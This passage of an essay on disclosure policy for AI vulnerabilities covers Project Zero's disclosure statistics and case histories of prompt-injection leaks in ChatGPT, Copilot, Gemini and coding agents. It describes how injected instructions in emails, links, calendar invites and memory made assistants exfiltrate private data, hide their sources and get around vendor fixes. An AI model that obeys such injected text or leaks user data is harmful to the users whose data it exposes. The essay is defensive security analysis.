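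### Project Zero's trial of early notices

Project Zero's Reporting Transparency trial, under which it has published early notices since 29 July 2025, is the closest thing to a test of partial disclosure. Its tables also list how long each fix took, including for reports filed from 1 June, before the notices began.

Google Project Zero's table for 2025 contains 37 fixed flaws, not counting a duplicate row. The listed fix times range from 1 to 201 days, with a median of 75. Thirteen fixes (35%) are listed as taking more than 90 days, although the dates given for one of them are exactly 90 days apart. One more report was still unfixed past its deadline when Project Zero last updated the table in March 2026.

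Google Project Zero's table for 2026, updated on 3 November, includes 46 reports that were at least 90 days old. Their median time to fix is about 70 days, counting the unfixed ones as slow, and nine of them (20%) went past 90 days. The table's 57 fixed flaws have a median of 42 days, which suggests a large improvement, but they are a less fair sample because another 44 reports hadn't reached their deadline and any slow fixes among them are still to come.

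Project Zero's older record goes back to February 2015, when it began offering vendors a grace period of up to 14 extra days if a fix was nearly ready. By its count of 29 July 2025, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, which together make up the 96.9% that Project Zero describes as fixed under deadline. The table below gives the trial's figures on the same basis and includes flaws that vendors hadn't fixed.

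| Reports | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed within 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 97% |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 66% | 87% |
| 2026, at least 90 days old | 46 | 80% | 87% |

One of the unfixed 2026 reports was 92 days old, so the vendor could still fix it within the longer limit. Even so, vendors met the deadline less often during the trial than before it.

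The notices did not necessarily slow the fixes. Project Zero announces every report, so there is no group of similar, unannounced flaws for comparison. The three slowest fixes took about 200 days each and were for flaws it had reported in June 2025, about six weeks before the first notices.

The mix of products also changed. Apple doesn't appear in the 2025 table but received 44 of the 107 reports in 2026. The developers of FreeType, a free font library, fixed four flaws in 2026 within four days each, which would lower that year's median even if no vendor had become faster. Comparisons of the same product in both years give mixed results. The median for Adobe's DNG SDK, a toolkit for photo files, fell from 49 days to 41, while the median for Samsung's image codecs rose from 54 days to about 76.

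The number of reports also rose, from 39 in the last seven months of 2025 to 107 in the first ten months of 2026. Apple received 14 on 25 August alone. A vendor that receives 14 reports in a day may take longer over each, regardless of what the public knows.

The trial's main aim was to shorten the upstream patch gap. The tables have a column for the first known user device with the fix, but it reads "Unknown" for 65 of the 94 fixed flaws. Only one entry shows a measurable delay, for a Samsung fix of 7 October 2025 that reached a phone three weeks later. Willis conceded at the launch that the notices might just be unwelcome noise for vendors with no other companies downstream, but said they were a minority of the vendors Project Zero reported to. Apple's share of the 2026 reports weakens that defence, since Apple delivers fixes to its own devices.

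In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the trial's added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also objected that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the flaws listed at the time were in Google's own products. The later record partly supports the reader. Ten reports in the two tables were still open on day 104, and nine of them concerned Google products such as Android and the Pixel phone.

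Google responds to the worry about attackers by calling a notice "an alert, not a blueprint". Willis promised to release no technical details or demonstration code before the deadline. Project Zero argues that even its full reports on unfixed flaws have a neutral short-term effect on attackers, because a typical report covers one flaw in a chain, and anyone able to build the rest of the chain could usually manage without the report. This is plausible, but the tables don't record attacks, so they can't show whether the notices have sped up attackers.

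Project Zero has better evidence for its deadlines than for its notices. Before it used deadlines, many fixes took more than six months and vendors left some flaws unfixed. Later, one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. But these are before-and-after comparisons of a few vendors. Project Zero chose them, and they support its own policy.

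### Which results apply to AI products

Most of these results should hold for ordinary bugs in AI products, such as the library fault that exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles. Customers can complain to an AI company as easily as to any other software company, so publicity probably makes it work faster too. But the patching study measured only when a fix came out, not whether anyone later got around it. A prompt injection fix that comes out 29 days sooner may just be a weak filter that attackers also get around sooner.

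Attacks rise after a patch only if attackers can study the patch and some users haven't installed it. A server-side fix removes both conditions, but they remain for any part of an AI product that runs on users' computers.

Mitra and Ransbotham's result may only partly apply to AI products. Full disclosure should make attacks start sooner, as it did for other software, but they will also end sooner only if defenders have a countermeasure that keeps working. If the cause remains and attackers can reword the attack, they have less reason to stop, and users face earlier attacks without getting the full benefit of early publication.

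Rediscovery rates are difficult to define for prompt injection. Suppose two people hide differently worded instructions in calendar invitations and both get the same assistant to leak private appointments. They found two separate flaws if each wording counts as its own, but if flaws are grouped by cause, the second person rediscovered the first person's flaw, as did everyone else who tried something similar. Depending on the definition, the rate could be close to zero or close to 100%. The higher figure is more relevant when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

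Project Zero's argument that its reports barely help attackers is also weaker for AI products. Project Zero says that attackers who do reuse published flaws prefer design flaws and logic errors that need little further work. Many prompt injections fit that description, and they may not need to be combined with other flaws.

Early notices may also be less useful to other companies. A phone maker knows which video decoder it ships, so it can act on a notice that names the decoder, but a company with a competing AI assistant can't tell from a rival's name whether its own product has the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers several times brought them flaws affecting more than one AI developer and wanted to know where to report them. The other developers could not have used a notice that listed only a vendor, a product and a date.

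## Case histories of AI assistant leaks that returned after a fix

Similar leaks have returned in AI assistants several times after the vendor released a fix. The finders have often published the dates and described how they found the leaks. Their reports let readers estimate how long some fixes lasted and what the next finder needed to know.

These cases can't show what share of fixes fail, because nobody writes a second report when a fix holds. Most of the people who found these leaks work for security firms that profit from attention. Radware, for example, ends its reports on ChatGPT by inviting readers to try its own protection for AI agents. The dates in such reports are probably more reliable than the claims to be first.

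Most of the leaks carry private data out in a web address. Opening a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker who gets an assistant to open an address containing private data can read the data in the site's logs. The assistant may open the address itself, or it may display an image that the user's browser loads automatically. A vendor can try to block the injected instruction that causes the leak, but no vendor can reliably stop prompt injection, so many of the fixes below try to keep the data from leaving instead.

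### ChatGPT

OpenAI has known about this kind of leak since early 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it by email. Rehberger recalls in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that OpenAI had no bug bounty then and little interest in fixing the problem. He also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2023 by restricting which images the browser could load. In December, OpenAI added a check called url_safe, which decided whether an address was safe to show, but left it out of some places, including its iPhone and Mac apps. Rehberger found several ways around the check and presented some of them at a conference in late 2024.

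The security firm Tenable also found a way around url_safe and reported it on 10 December 2024. The check always trusted links to bing.com, and some of those links forward the visitor to other sites. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) acknowledges similar work by Rehberger, which the researchers learned of only after sending their report. According to Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), which describes another flaw, the firm asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024, and the Guardian published a related article the next day. OpenAI had fixed neither flaw when Tenable published the advisories.

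A third Tenable report, about links that open ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in, led to a fix that failed. ChatGPT submitted the prompt without asking, so one click could run an attacker's instructions. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), Tenable reported the flaw on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI announced on 30 April that every user had the fix. On 6 May Tenable noticed that the problem persisted, and two days later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. OpenAI announced a second fix on 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish.

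Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published on 5 November 2025, combines these findings with others in a list of seven vulnerabilities and techniques. One lets text on a web page plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts it keeps about a user between conversations. Tenable wrote that OpenAI had worked with it to fix some of the problems, but that several of the attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5.

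Meanwhile, Radware had found a leak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which one email with hidden instructions makes Deep Research send private details from the user's inbox to an attacker. Radware reported the leak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged the flaw on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the finding on 18 September, and its technical post included the full text of an email that had worked before the fix.

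Dan Goodin of Ars Technica explains in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) that OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak by allowing ChatGPT to open URLs only exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add private data to them. On 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around this rule. An attacker could supply many complete URLs in advance and infer the data from which ones ChatGPT opened. Goodin writes that finding this bypass took Radware only "modest effort".

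Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the report on the revived attack, describes a second safeguard that failed. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it was already using connected apps such as Gmail, but not from reading its memory first and a connected app afterwards. An attacker who planted instructions in memory could repeat the theft in later conversations. Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, and SecurityBrief's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026) covered the disclosure on 8 January.

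### Microsoft Copilot

Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, reported the EchoLeak vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker could send an employee one email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, leak private data when the employee later asked an ordinary question. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft finalised the patch in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

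Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack got past four safeguards. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed the email because the email's instructions seemed to address the human recipient. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but not those written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, so Aim Labs used an approved Microsoft service that fetched outside pages on request. The email also said never to mention it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, treats the attack as a breach of the boundary between outside text and an organisation's own data.

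Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, meaning the victim doesn't have to click anything. Rehberger also calls the leak he reported to OpenAI in 2023 zero-click. Both descriptions are defensible, because Ravia excludes earlier attacks in which the user pointed the chatbot to a malicious page or the attacker could obtain only very limited data.

The next Copilot leak came from a different line of research. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, describes a link that, after one click, made Copilot Personal, the consumer version, run an attacker's instructions and leak the user's data. Varonis credits Tenable with earlier work on the same kind of link in ChatGPT, and the firm LayerX with similar work on the AI search engine Perplexity. It calls EchoLeak fundamentally different. Red Hot Cyber (2026) dates the report to 31 August 2025 and the fix to 13 January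 2026. On 14 January, *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) described the attack as newly disclosed.

In June Varonis published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot similar to Reprompt, which it had said in January did not affect organisations using that product. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) combines the prefilled link with two older kinds of web bug, so that one click could leak emails, calendar entries and files. Varonis was "surprised" that the link trick worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated it critical, although The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft's numerical score was 6.5 out of 10.

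In December 2025, Varonis told Microsoft about another leak in Copilot Personal, which also began with a prefilled link but used an undocumented setting to run the prompt automatically. Microsoft had known about this related flaw for at least two weeks when Varonis published the details of Reprompt in January. It shipped the patches seven months later, on 18 August 2026, the same day that Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) appeared.

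### Google Gemini

Google's Gemini assistant has had a similar series of findings. In 2025 the security firm SafeBreach showed that hidden instructions in a calendar invitation could make Gemini misuse its access to the user's accounts. In January 2026 another firm, Miggo, published a calendar attack that leaked the details of private meetings. Any changes Google made after the first finding did not stop all attacks through the calendar. SafeBreach also reported a voice-assistant flaw on 17 August 2025. Google fixed it on 14 November, after 89 days, which is one day less than the deadline Project Zero gives vendors.

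### The intervals compared

The table gives the dates for the ChatGPT and Copilot findings and shows what each one extended. "Link prompt" is Tenable's finding about links that open ChatGPT with a prompt filled in.

| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix | Published | Extension | Finder of the earlier flaw | Credits earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months | 11 June 2025 | None in this table | – | – |
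| Link prompt (ChatGPT) | 15 April 2025 | 30 April, then 11 July 2025 | 15 days, then 87 in total | Planned for 14 July 2025 | None in this table | – | – |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | 18 September 2025 | Similar leak in another product, by a new route | Another team | Yes, EchoLeak |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days | By 14 January 2026 | Transfers the link prompt | Another team | Yes, Tenable |
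| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days | 8 January 2026 | Gets around ShadowLeak's fix | Same team | Yes, ShadowLeak |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months | 18 August 2026 | Combines the link with a hidden setting | Same team | Yes, Reprompt |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Not public | Early June 2026 | Unknown | 15 June 2026 | Transfers Reprompt's link and combines it with web bugs | Same team | Yes, Reprompt |

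Attackers are not known to have used any of these leaks. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in real attacks. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) found no reports of attacks using SearchLeak, and Varonis had seen no sign of attacks using CoSnitch. The Radware and Tenable reports describe only the researchers' own tests.

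This is weak evidence that no attacks took place. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's computers, and Radware points out that a customer's security tools could not detect the transfer. Only the vendor has the logs that would reveal such a theft, and even it may struggle to recognise one, because the assistant routinely opens web addresses. Varonis makes the same point about CoSnitch.

### How long the fixes held

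OpenAI's first fix for the link prompt lasted at most six days after it reached everyone. Its fix for ShadowLeak lasted seven or eight weeks before Radware reported a bypass. Both figures are upper limits, because somebody else may have bypassed either fix earlier without reporting it. The ShadowLeak fix may have been open to bypass from its first day in August 2025, because Rehberger had already described the trick of using prepared addresses in 2023.

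In both cases the second repair took longer than the first. OpenAI needed 15 days for its first attempt to fix the link prompt and another 66 after Tenable noticed that it had failed. It needed about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and then 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. The bypass multiplier in the theory section is based on the assumption that every repair takes equally long, so it would underestimate the exposure here. A likely reason the second repairs took longer is that OpenAI tried the easier ones first, but ZombieAgent also included new attacks on memory, which may have added to the work.

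The first fix for the link prompt took OpenAI 15 days, but users waited 87 days for the one it announced in July. A record that listed only the first fix would leave out the longer wait, and any statistic based on the date of the first patch has the same problem.

Tenable discovered the failed fix early partly because OpenAI told it when the fix had reached everyone, and Tenable checked the fix within a week. OpenAI didn't tell Radware when it fixed ShadowLeak in August, and Radware reported the bypass 23 days after OpenAI finally acknowledged the flaw. Two cases are weak evidence, but asking the finder to test a fix takes little effort and reveals nothing to attackers.

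It is less clear that Microsoft's fixes failed. SearchLeak affected a different product, and Varonis had reported CoSnitch before the Reprompt fix came out, so neither shows that anyone got around that fix. They do show that Microsoft dealt with the first report without removing the shared entry point from all versions of Copilot. The link trick was public for Copilot Personal from mid-January, but Microsoft 365 Copilot remained open to SearchLeak until early June. In between, an attacker who had read about Reprompt could have tried the same trick on the business version, although getting the data out would also have required the other two bugs.

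EchoLeak's fix also left a similar route open. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser loads an image from an approved Microsoft service (Teams in EchoLeak, Bing's image search in SearchLeak), and the service then contacts the attacker's site. Microsoft may well have closed the Teams route completely in May 2025, but the Bing route was still open a year later.

### What the later finders needed to know

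Partial disclosure protects users less when someone can extend an attack knowing only that this type of leak is possible, without the full details.

Radware's account of ShadowLeak suggests that a rough idea was enough for professionals to build the attack. Its researchers first asked ChatGPT for the data openly, then disguised the request, and ChatGPT refused both times. They then asked it what tools it had and studied the reasoning it displayed, which helped them see why attempts were failing. After several more changes, the attack worked every time. EchoLeak could have given them the general idea, but most of the work was trial and error on the product itself. Radware may also have started before Aim Labs published EchoLeak, since it reported ShadowLeak only seven days later.

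For its Reprompt attack on Copilot, Varonis needed one fact from earlier work, that a link can carry a prompt that the assistant then runs. That fact fits in one sentence, and anyone who uses such links can see it in the browser's address bar. Tenable planned to publish its ChatGPT advisory on 14 July 2025, and Varonis reported the Copilot version seven weeks later. Varonis had to find the rest itself, including that Copilot's protection against leaking data covered only the first request in a series.

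CoSnitch is unusual because Copilot itself revealed the detail the researchers needed. Varonis asked it how a prompt could run without the user's approval. Copilot said this was impossible and explained why. The researchers used each explanation to ask another question until Copilot named an undocumented setting, which it said was disabled but which still worked. If an assistant can describe its own workings this way, withholding a technical detail may delay attackers less than it would with ordinary software.

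Publishing the details of EchoLeak probably made little difference to SearchLeak. In 2025, Ravia had published Microsoft's full list of approved image sites, which included Bing. But Microsoft's web page has to send that list to every visitor's browser, so a researcher could have looked it up in minutes. Varonis doesn't mention EchoLeak in its account of SearchLeak.

ZombieAgent also shows that an embargo can keep little secret. Radware kept its report private from 26 September until January. On 5 November, 41 days before OpenAI's fix, Tenable published a closely related trick for leaking data one letter at a time through prepared links. Rehberger had described the same idea two years earlier. The embargo still protected one useful fact, that the idea worked against OpenAI's newest rule.

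All of these finders are professionals, who can fill gaps that would stop other people. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication most helps attackers who can use a finding but couldn't have made it, and these reports contain no evidence about what such attackers need. The full email that Radware printed is more worrying than a general description of ShadowLeak because of what it could give those attackers. The email no longer worked when Radware published it, but for the next 89 days, until the ZombieAgent fix, a reader had most of a working attack and could have found the remaining idea on Rehberger's blog.

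Radware could have described the danger in September and withheld the email until outsiders had tested the fix. Ordinary users would have lost almost nothing, though companies that test their own defences would have had to do without a realistic example.

### Whether publicity led to better fixes

Tenable's record of the link prompt is the best evidence that a deadline speeds up a vendor. On 7 June OpenAI was still working on the second fix. Tenable gave two weeks' notice of publication on 29 June and sent a final reminder on 10 July. OpenAI announced the fix the next day. The fix might have been ready then anyway, but the timing makes it likely that the deadline helped.

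Actual publication did less to get the url_safe bypass fixed. Tenable published it in 2025 with no fix available, after repeatedly asking OpenAI for updates. Rehberger dates further improvements to url_safe to around August, but Tenable still used the bypass to leak data from ChatGPT 5 in its November demonstrations. This may be because the two fixes differed in difficulty. For the link prompt, OpenAI mainly had to stop ChatGPT from submitting prompts that arrived from other websites. Deciding which web addresses an assistant can safely open, as the url_safe fix required, is much harder to do by a given date.

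Publicity about Reprompt can't have hurried Microsoft much in fixing CoSnitch, which it patched 217 days after Reprompt. The publicity also didn't lead Microsoft to quickly close the same entry point in its business product. Vendors often treat a report as a list of things to block, and the Reprompt report didn't include either of these flaws.

OpenAI's fixes have nevertheless become broader. The first checked whether an address looked trustworthy, and the second stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. OpenAI described a third in January 2026. ChatGPT now opens an address automatically only if OpenAI's separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for an alternative or warns the user. An address containing a user's private data is unlikely to be in the crawler's records. OpenAI also explained that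 trusting whole websites isn't enough because a trusted site may forward the visitor elsewhere. Tenable had demonstrated that weakness with Bing links a year earlier.

OpenAI's post came 20 days after the ZombieAgent disclosure but doesn't mention any of these findings. The new rule could be a response to them, or OpenAI could have been developing it for months. Either way, OpenAI took almost three years from Rehberger's first report to describe a safeguard this broad. Many public demonstrations came in between, so if publicity led to the broader fix, it took more than one announcement.

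The third approach also has a gap, which Rehberger says OpenAI acknowledges in its accompanying technical paper. An attacker can still use prepared addresses that the crawler has already recorded, and the owner of a large website probably has enough of them to encode letters and numbers. Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement because it complicates attacks. He suggests also stopping the assistant from opening the same address twice in one session, which would make it harder to spell out a word with repeated letters. He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the safeguard and may leave it out of new features, as happened with the iPhone and Mac apps.

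## Case histories of private, delayed and unfixed reports

OpenAI and Microsoft produced fixes for most of the leaks in the last section, though some of those fixes failed. In other cases, the finder kept quiet for months and the vendor still had little or nothing to release. Whether the silence was worthwhile depends on what the vendor could have changed in that time and how soon other people found the same flaw.

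### Prompt injection from May to September 2022

Preamble, a small AI security company, appears to have found prompt injection first. In early May 2022 its staff were testing GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that developers could build into their own products. They noticed that GPT-3 would ignore its previous instructions if its input included an instruction to do so. In one early test, they also told it to classify a sentence about bananas as false.

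According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May, the day of the discovery. Preamble says OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May, then kept the finding private. Its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, recalls in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that the attack seemed too simple and too effective to share. Preamble also filed for patents on defences, so it may have had a commercial reason to wait.

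On 5 September, 125 days after the report, Preamble's researchers and a colleague at Tufts University posted the preprint *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). In it they announced a major security vulnerability in GPT-3 and printed the pattern of the attack. Six days later, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter that got far more attention. Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

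Preamble released its account of the May report on 22 September. Jon Cefalu, who says he discovered the flaw, wrote in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) that Preamble did so because the issue was being widely reported and people had begun to use the attack. Selvi (2022) later wrote in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* that the flaw stayed private until Goodside's post. That overlooks the preprint, but it is probably right about when most people heard of the flaw.

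The flaw was still unfixed when Goodside posted about it, 131 days after the report. Preamble concedes in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) that no quick fix existed and that the flaw remained when others found it. Keeping the report private may have delayed attacks. On 15 September, four days after Goodside's post, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer messages about remote work. Users immediately began hijacking it, and one got it to threaten the president. Cefalu's comment implies that he knew of no attacks before that month.

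But attackers had little to gain in 2022, so the four months of silence mostly protected people from minor harm. McHugh points out that the models of the time had no access to company databases or outside networks, so an attacker could do little more than corrupt a classification or get a model to write something offensive.

Because the report stayed private, other people also couldn't test defences against the attack. Preamble had privately proposed that models treat trusted and untrusted text differently. In September Willison publicly suggested much the same thing, and a reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took instructions and data separately and was still vulnerable. Goodside proposed putting the untrusted text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around that. Marco Buono showed that the attack could also work on a second AI system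 set up to detect it. The public discussion didn't find a fix, but it quickly showed that several obvious defences didn't work. By then OpenAI had had Preamble's report for four months, during which developers building on GPT-3 could have used those results.

An announcement in May probably wouldn't have led companies to design safer products, even though ChatGPT was still six months away. In September 2022 Willison warned that some systems perhaps shouldn't be built until someone had a robust solution. Three years later, in *The Summer of Johann*, he wrote that the industry had built them anyway. If companies ignored three years of public warnings, four more months of warning would probably have made little difference, so Preamble's silence likely did users little good or harm.

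### Two academic embargoes

Two groups of researchers, with several members in common, each gave OpenAI about 90 days' notice before publishing an attack on its models. In both cases, someone else found at least part of the attack before or soon after the embargo ended.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and print passages from its training data. For $200, the researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of web text. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports that the output included email addresses and phone numbers.

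Nasr and colleagues discovered the attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days, until 28 November, to publish. Including the 50 days before the report, users were exposed for 140 days between discovery and publication. In early August, before the team told OpenAI, several other people found the same odd behaviour, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter. Like Nasr and colleagues at first, they didn't realise that the strange text was training data.

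The method was already public when the embargo began, so the embargo could only keep secret what the method did. That may still have been worth doing, because someone who thinks a chatbot is babbling has no reason to collect the output and look for phone numbers in it.

OODA Loop reports that OpenAI addressed the immediate exploit, but that the researchers believed this blocked only the specific prompt and the model still retained its memorized training data. The researchers' blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes patching an exploit from fixing the underlying vulnerability. The researchers had also told the developers of the other models they studied, such as LLaMA and Falcon, but an embargo offered less protection for those models because people had already downloaded copies and could extract training data from them with known techniques.

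The other embargo led to clearer changes. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the last layer of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid queries. For a prompt p, this layer computes W · g(p), where g(p) is a list of h internal numbers and W is the layer's table of weights. The result is a list of scores, one for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries, while h is typically a few thousand. Because each list of scores comes from only h numbers, a table of more than h such lists has rank h, so anyone who collects enough of them can calculate h.

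The value of h is a clue to a model's total size, which companies keep secret. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the whole layer of two older models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation. They found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They had OpenAI's permission for the tests and deleted the data afterwards.

According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial models. They notified the vendors in December. Google changed its service after the 90 days had passed, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. The first version of the paper is dated 11 March, eight days later.

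Both companies restricted the same combination of features. Their services had let a customer adjust the score of any chosen word and also see the resulting probabilities, which together made the attack about ten times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction raises the cost without making the attack impossible, and their paper includes versions that don't need the probabilities. The most efficient of these takes 3.7 queries to learn each score, about 15 times as many as the original's 0.25. The finders published these ways around the fix themselves, but it still did what it was meant to do, which was to make the theft expensive.

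At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the hidden dimension, h, of its GPT-3.5 models. The same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently described the same weakness and estimated h for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Competitors therefore had an estimate anyway, and withholding the number did little more than leave it unconfirmed. Finlayson and colleagues also noted that customers could use the method to detect certain kinds of changes to a model.

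Carlini and colleagues cite this parallel discovery as a reason to publish, because if two teams can find a simple attack, malicious people probably can too. The researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable, so vendors didn't have to rely on competitors to pass on the report. They also told several services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked there.

The vendors' cooperation may not be typical. Most of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. An unknown researcher with the same finding might not have got permission to run the tests, let alone confirmation that the results were correct.

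### Reports that led to no fix

Before ChatGPT existed, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues told several companies that their commercial language systems could be misled by imperceptible changes to a text, such as an invisible character. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the team received little response, and most of the companies made no fix at the time.

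Invisible characters came up again in August 2025, when Johann Rehberger published almost daily reports on AI products under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". This time an attacker could use them to hide instructions to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Sourcegraph's Amp, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer all had this weakness. Sourcegraph had fixed it in Amp, according to the title of Rehberger's report on that agent.

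Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* (2025) lists 29 posts in the series. Rehberger had first reported the flaws privately. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that vendors had fixed many of them, and that the series also aimed to expose vendors that didn't respond. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised the first 15 posts and found an "alarming number" in which the vendor had not fixed the flaw within 90 or 120 days. In those cases, Rehberger published so that users could protect themselves.

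The reports with signs of a repair have something in common:

| Product | What a hidden instruction could do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Amp | Make the agent change its own settings and run any command | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | Make the agent change its own settings and stop asking for approval | CVE assigned |
| Cursor | Send out data through a diagram that loads an outside image | CVE assigned |
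| Claude Code | Send out data through network commands that needed no approval | CVE assigned |

In each of these cases, the vendor can close the route without making the tool much less useful. For example, a coding agent doesn't need to approve its own commands. By contrast, Rehberger's posts on Devin, OpenHands and Jules concern agents that could freely run commands or reach the internet, and the posts' titles mention neither a fix nor a CVE. The flaws may have been fixed anyway, but the titles fit Willison's impression that vendors mostly left a flaw alone when closing it would have made the tool much less useful.

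Users did not benefit from the 90 or 120 days of waiting to publish those flaws. Developers kept giving the agents access to their code and passwords without knowing the risk, and the vendors were not working on fixes that earlier publication could have disrupted. Publication then gave attackers the details, including working prompts in some posts. Rehberger had already used one of the attacks against Anthropic's Claude in October 2024, ten months before he published it for OpenHands, so an attacker who followed his blog could have tried it on OpenHands during those months.

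A vendor can also respond to a report while telling its users little. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he had found with two Johns Hopkins University researchers. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on three tools that developers attach to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The tools automatically read comments and proposed changes, which strangers can submit to public projects. Instructions hidden in that text could make an agent publish the project's secret access keys.

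The attack also worked on Copilot Agent with modest changes. Copilot Agent had three additional layers of protection, including a network firewall and a scanner for secrets, but Guan bypassed them all, according to a copy of his write-up on ThreatCluster.

All three companies paid for the report. Daily AI Bites' *The AI Agent Security Crisis Nobody's Talking About* (2026) lists payments of $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 for the Copilot finding. Claw Times, citing The Register, says that none of them issued a CVE or a public advisory. Guan said that some users had pinned their projects to an old, vulnerable version of a tool and would never learn that they needed to change it. Because these users don't get the usual signal to update, the patch gap has no obvious end.

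Daily AI Bites is slightly unfair to Anthropic when it accuses the companies of staying silent. By the site's account, Anthropic added a warning to the tool's documentation that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted contributions. That is a partial disclosure, with advice for users. But people installing the tool now are probably more likely to see the warning than people who installed it last year, and a project that invites contributions from strangers can't follow the advice without giving up much of the tool's value.

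### Bargury's case against embargoes

The security researcher Michael Bargury thinks private reporting is the wrong practice for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on his site mbgsec, he argues that an embargo makes sense only if a fix is coming. Prompt injection has no fix, he says, because a new working prompt often turns up the same day a vendor blocks the last one. Calling an injection "fixed" also leads the people defending a company to think the danger has passed.

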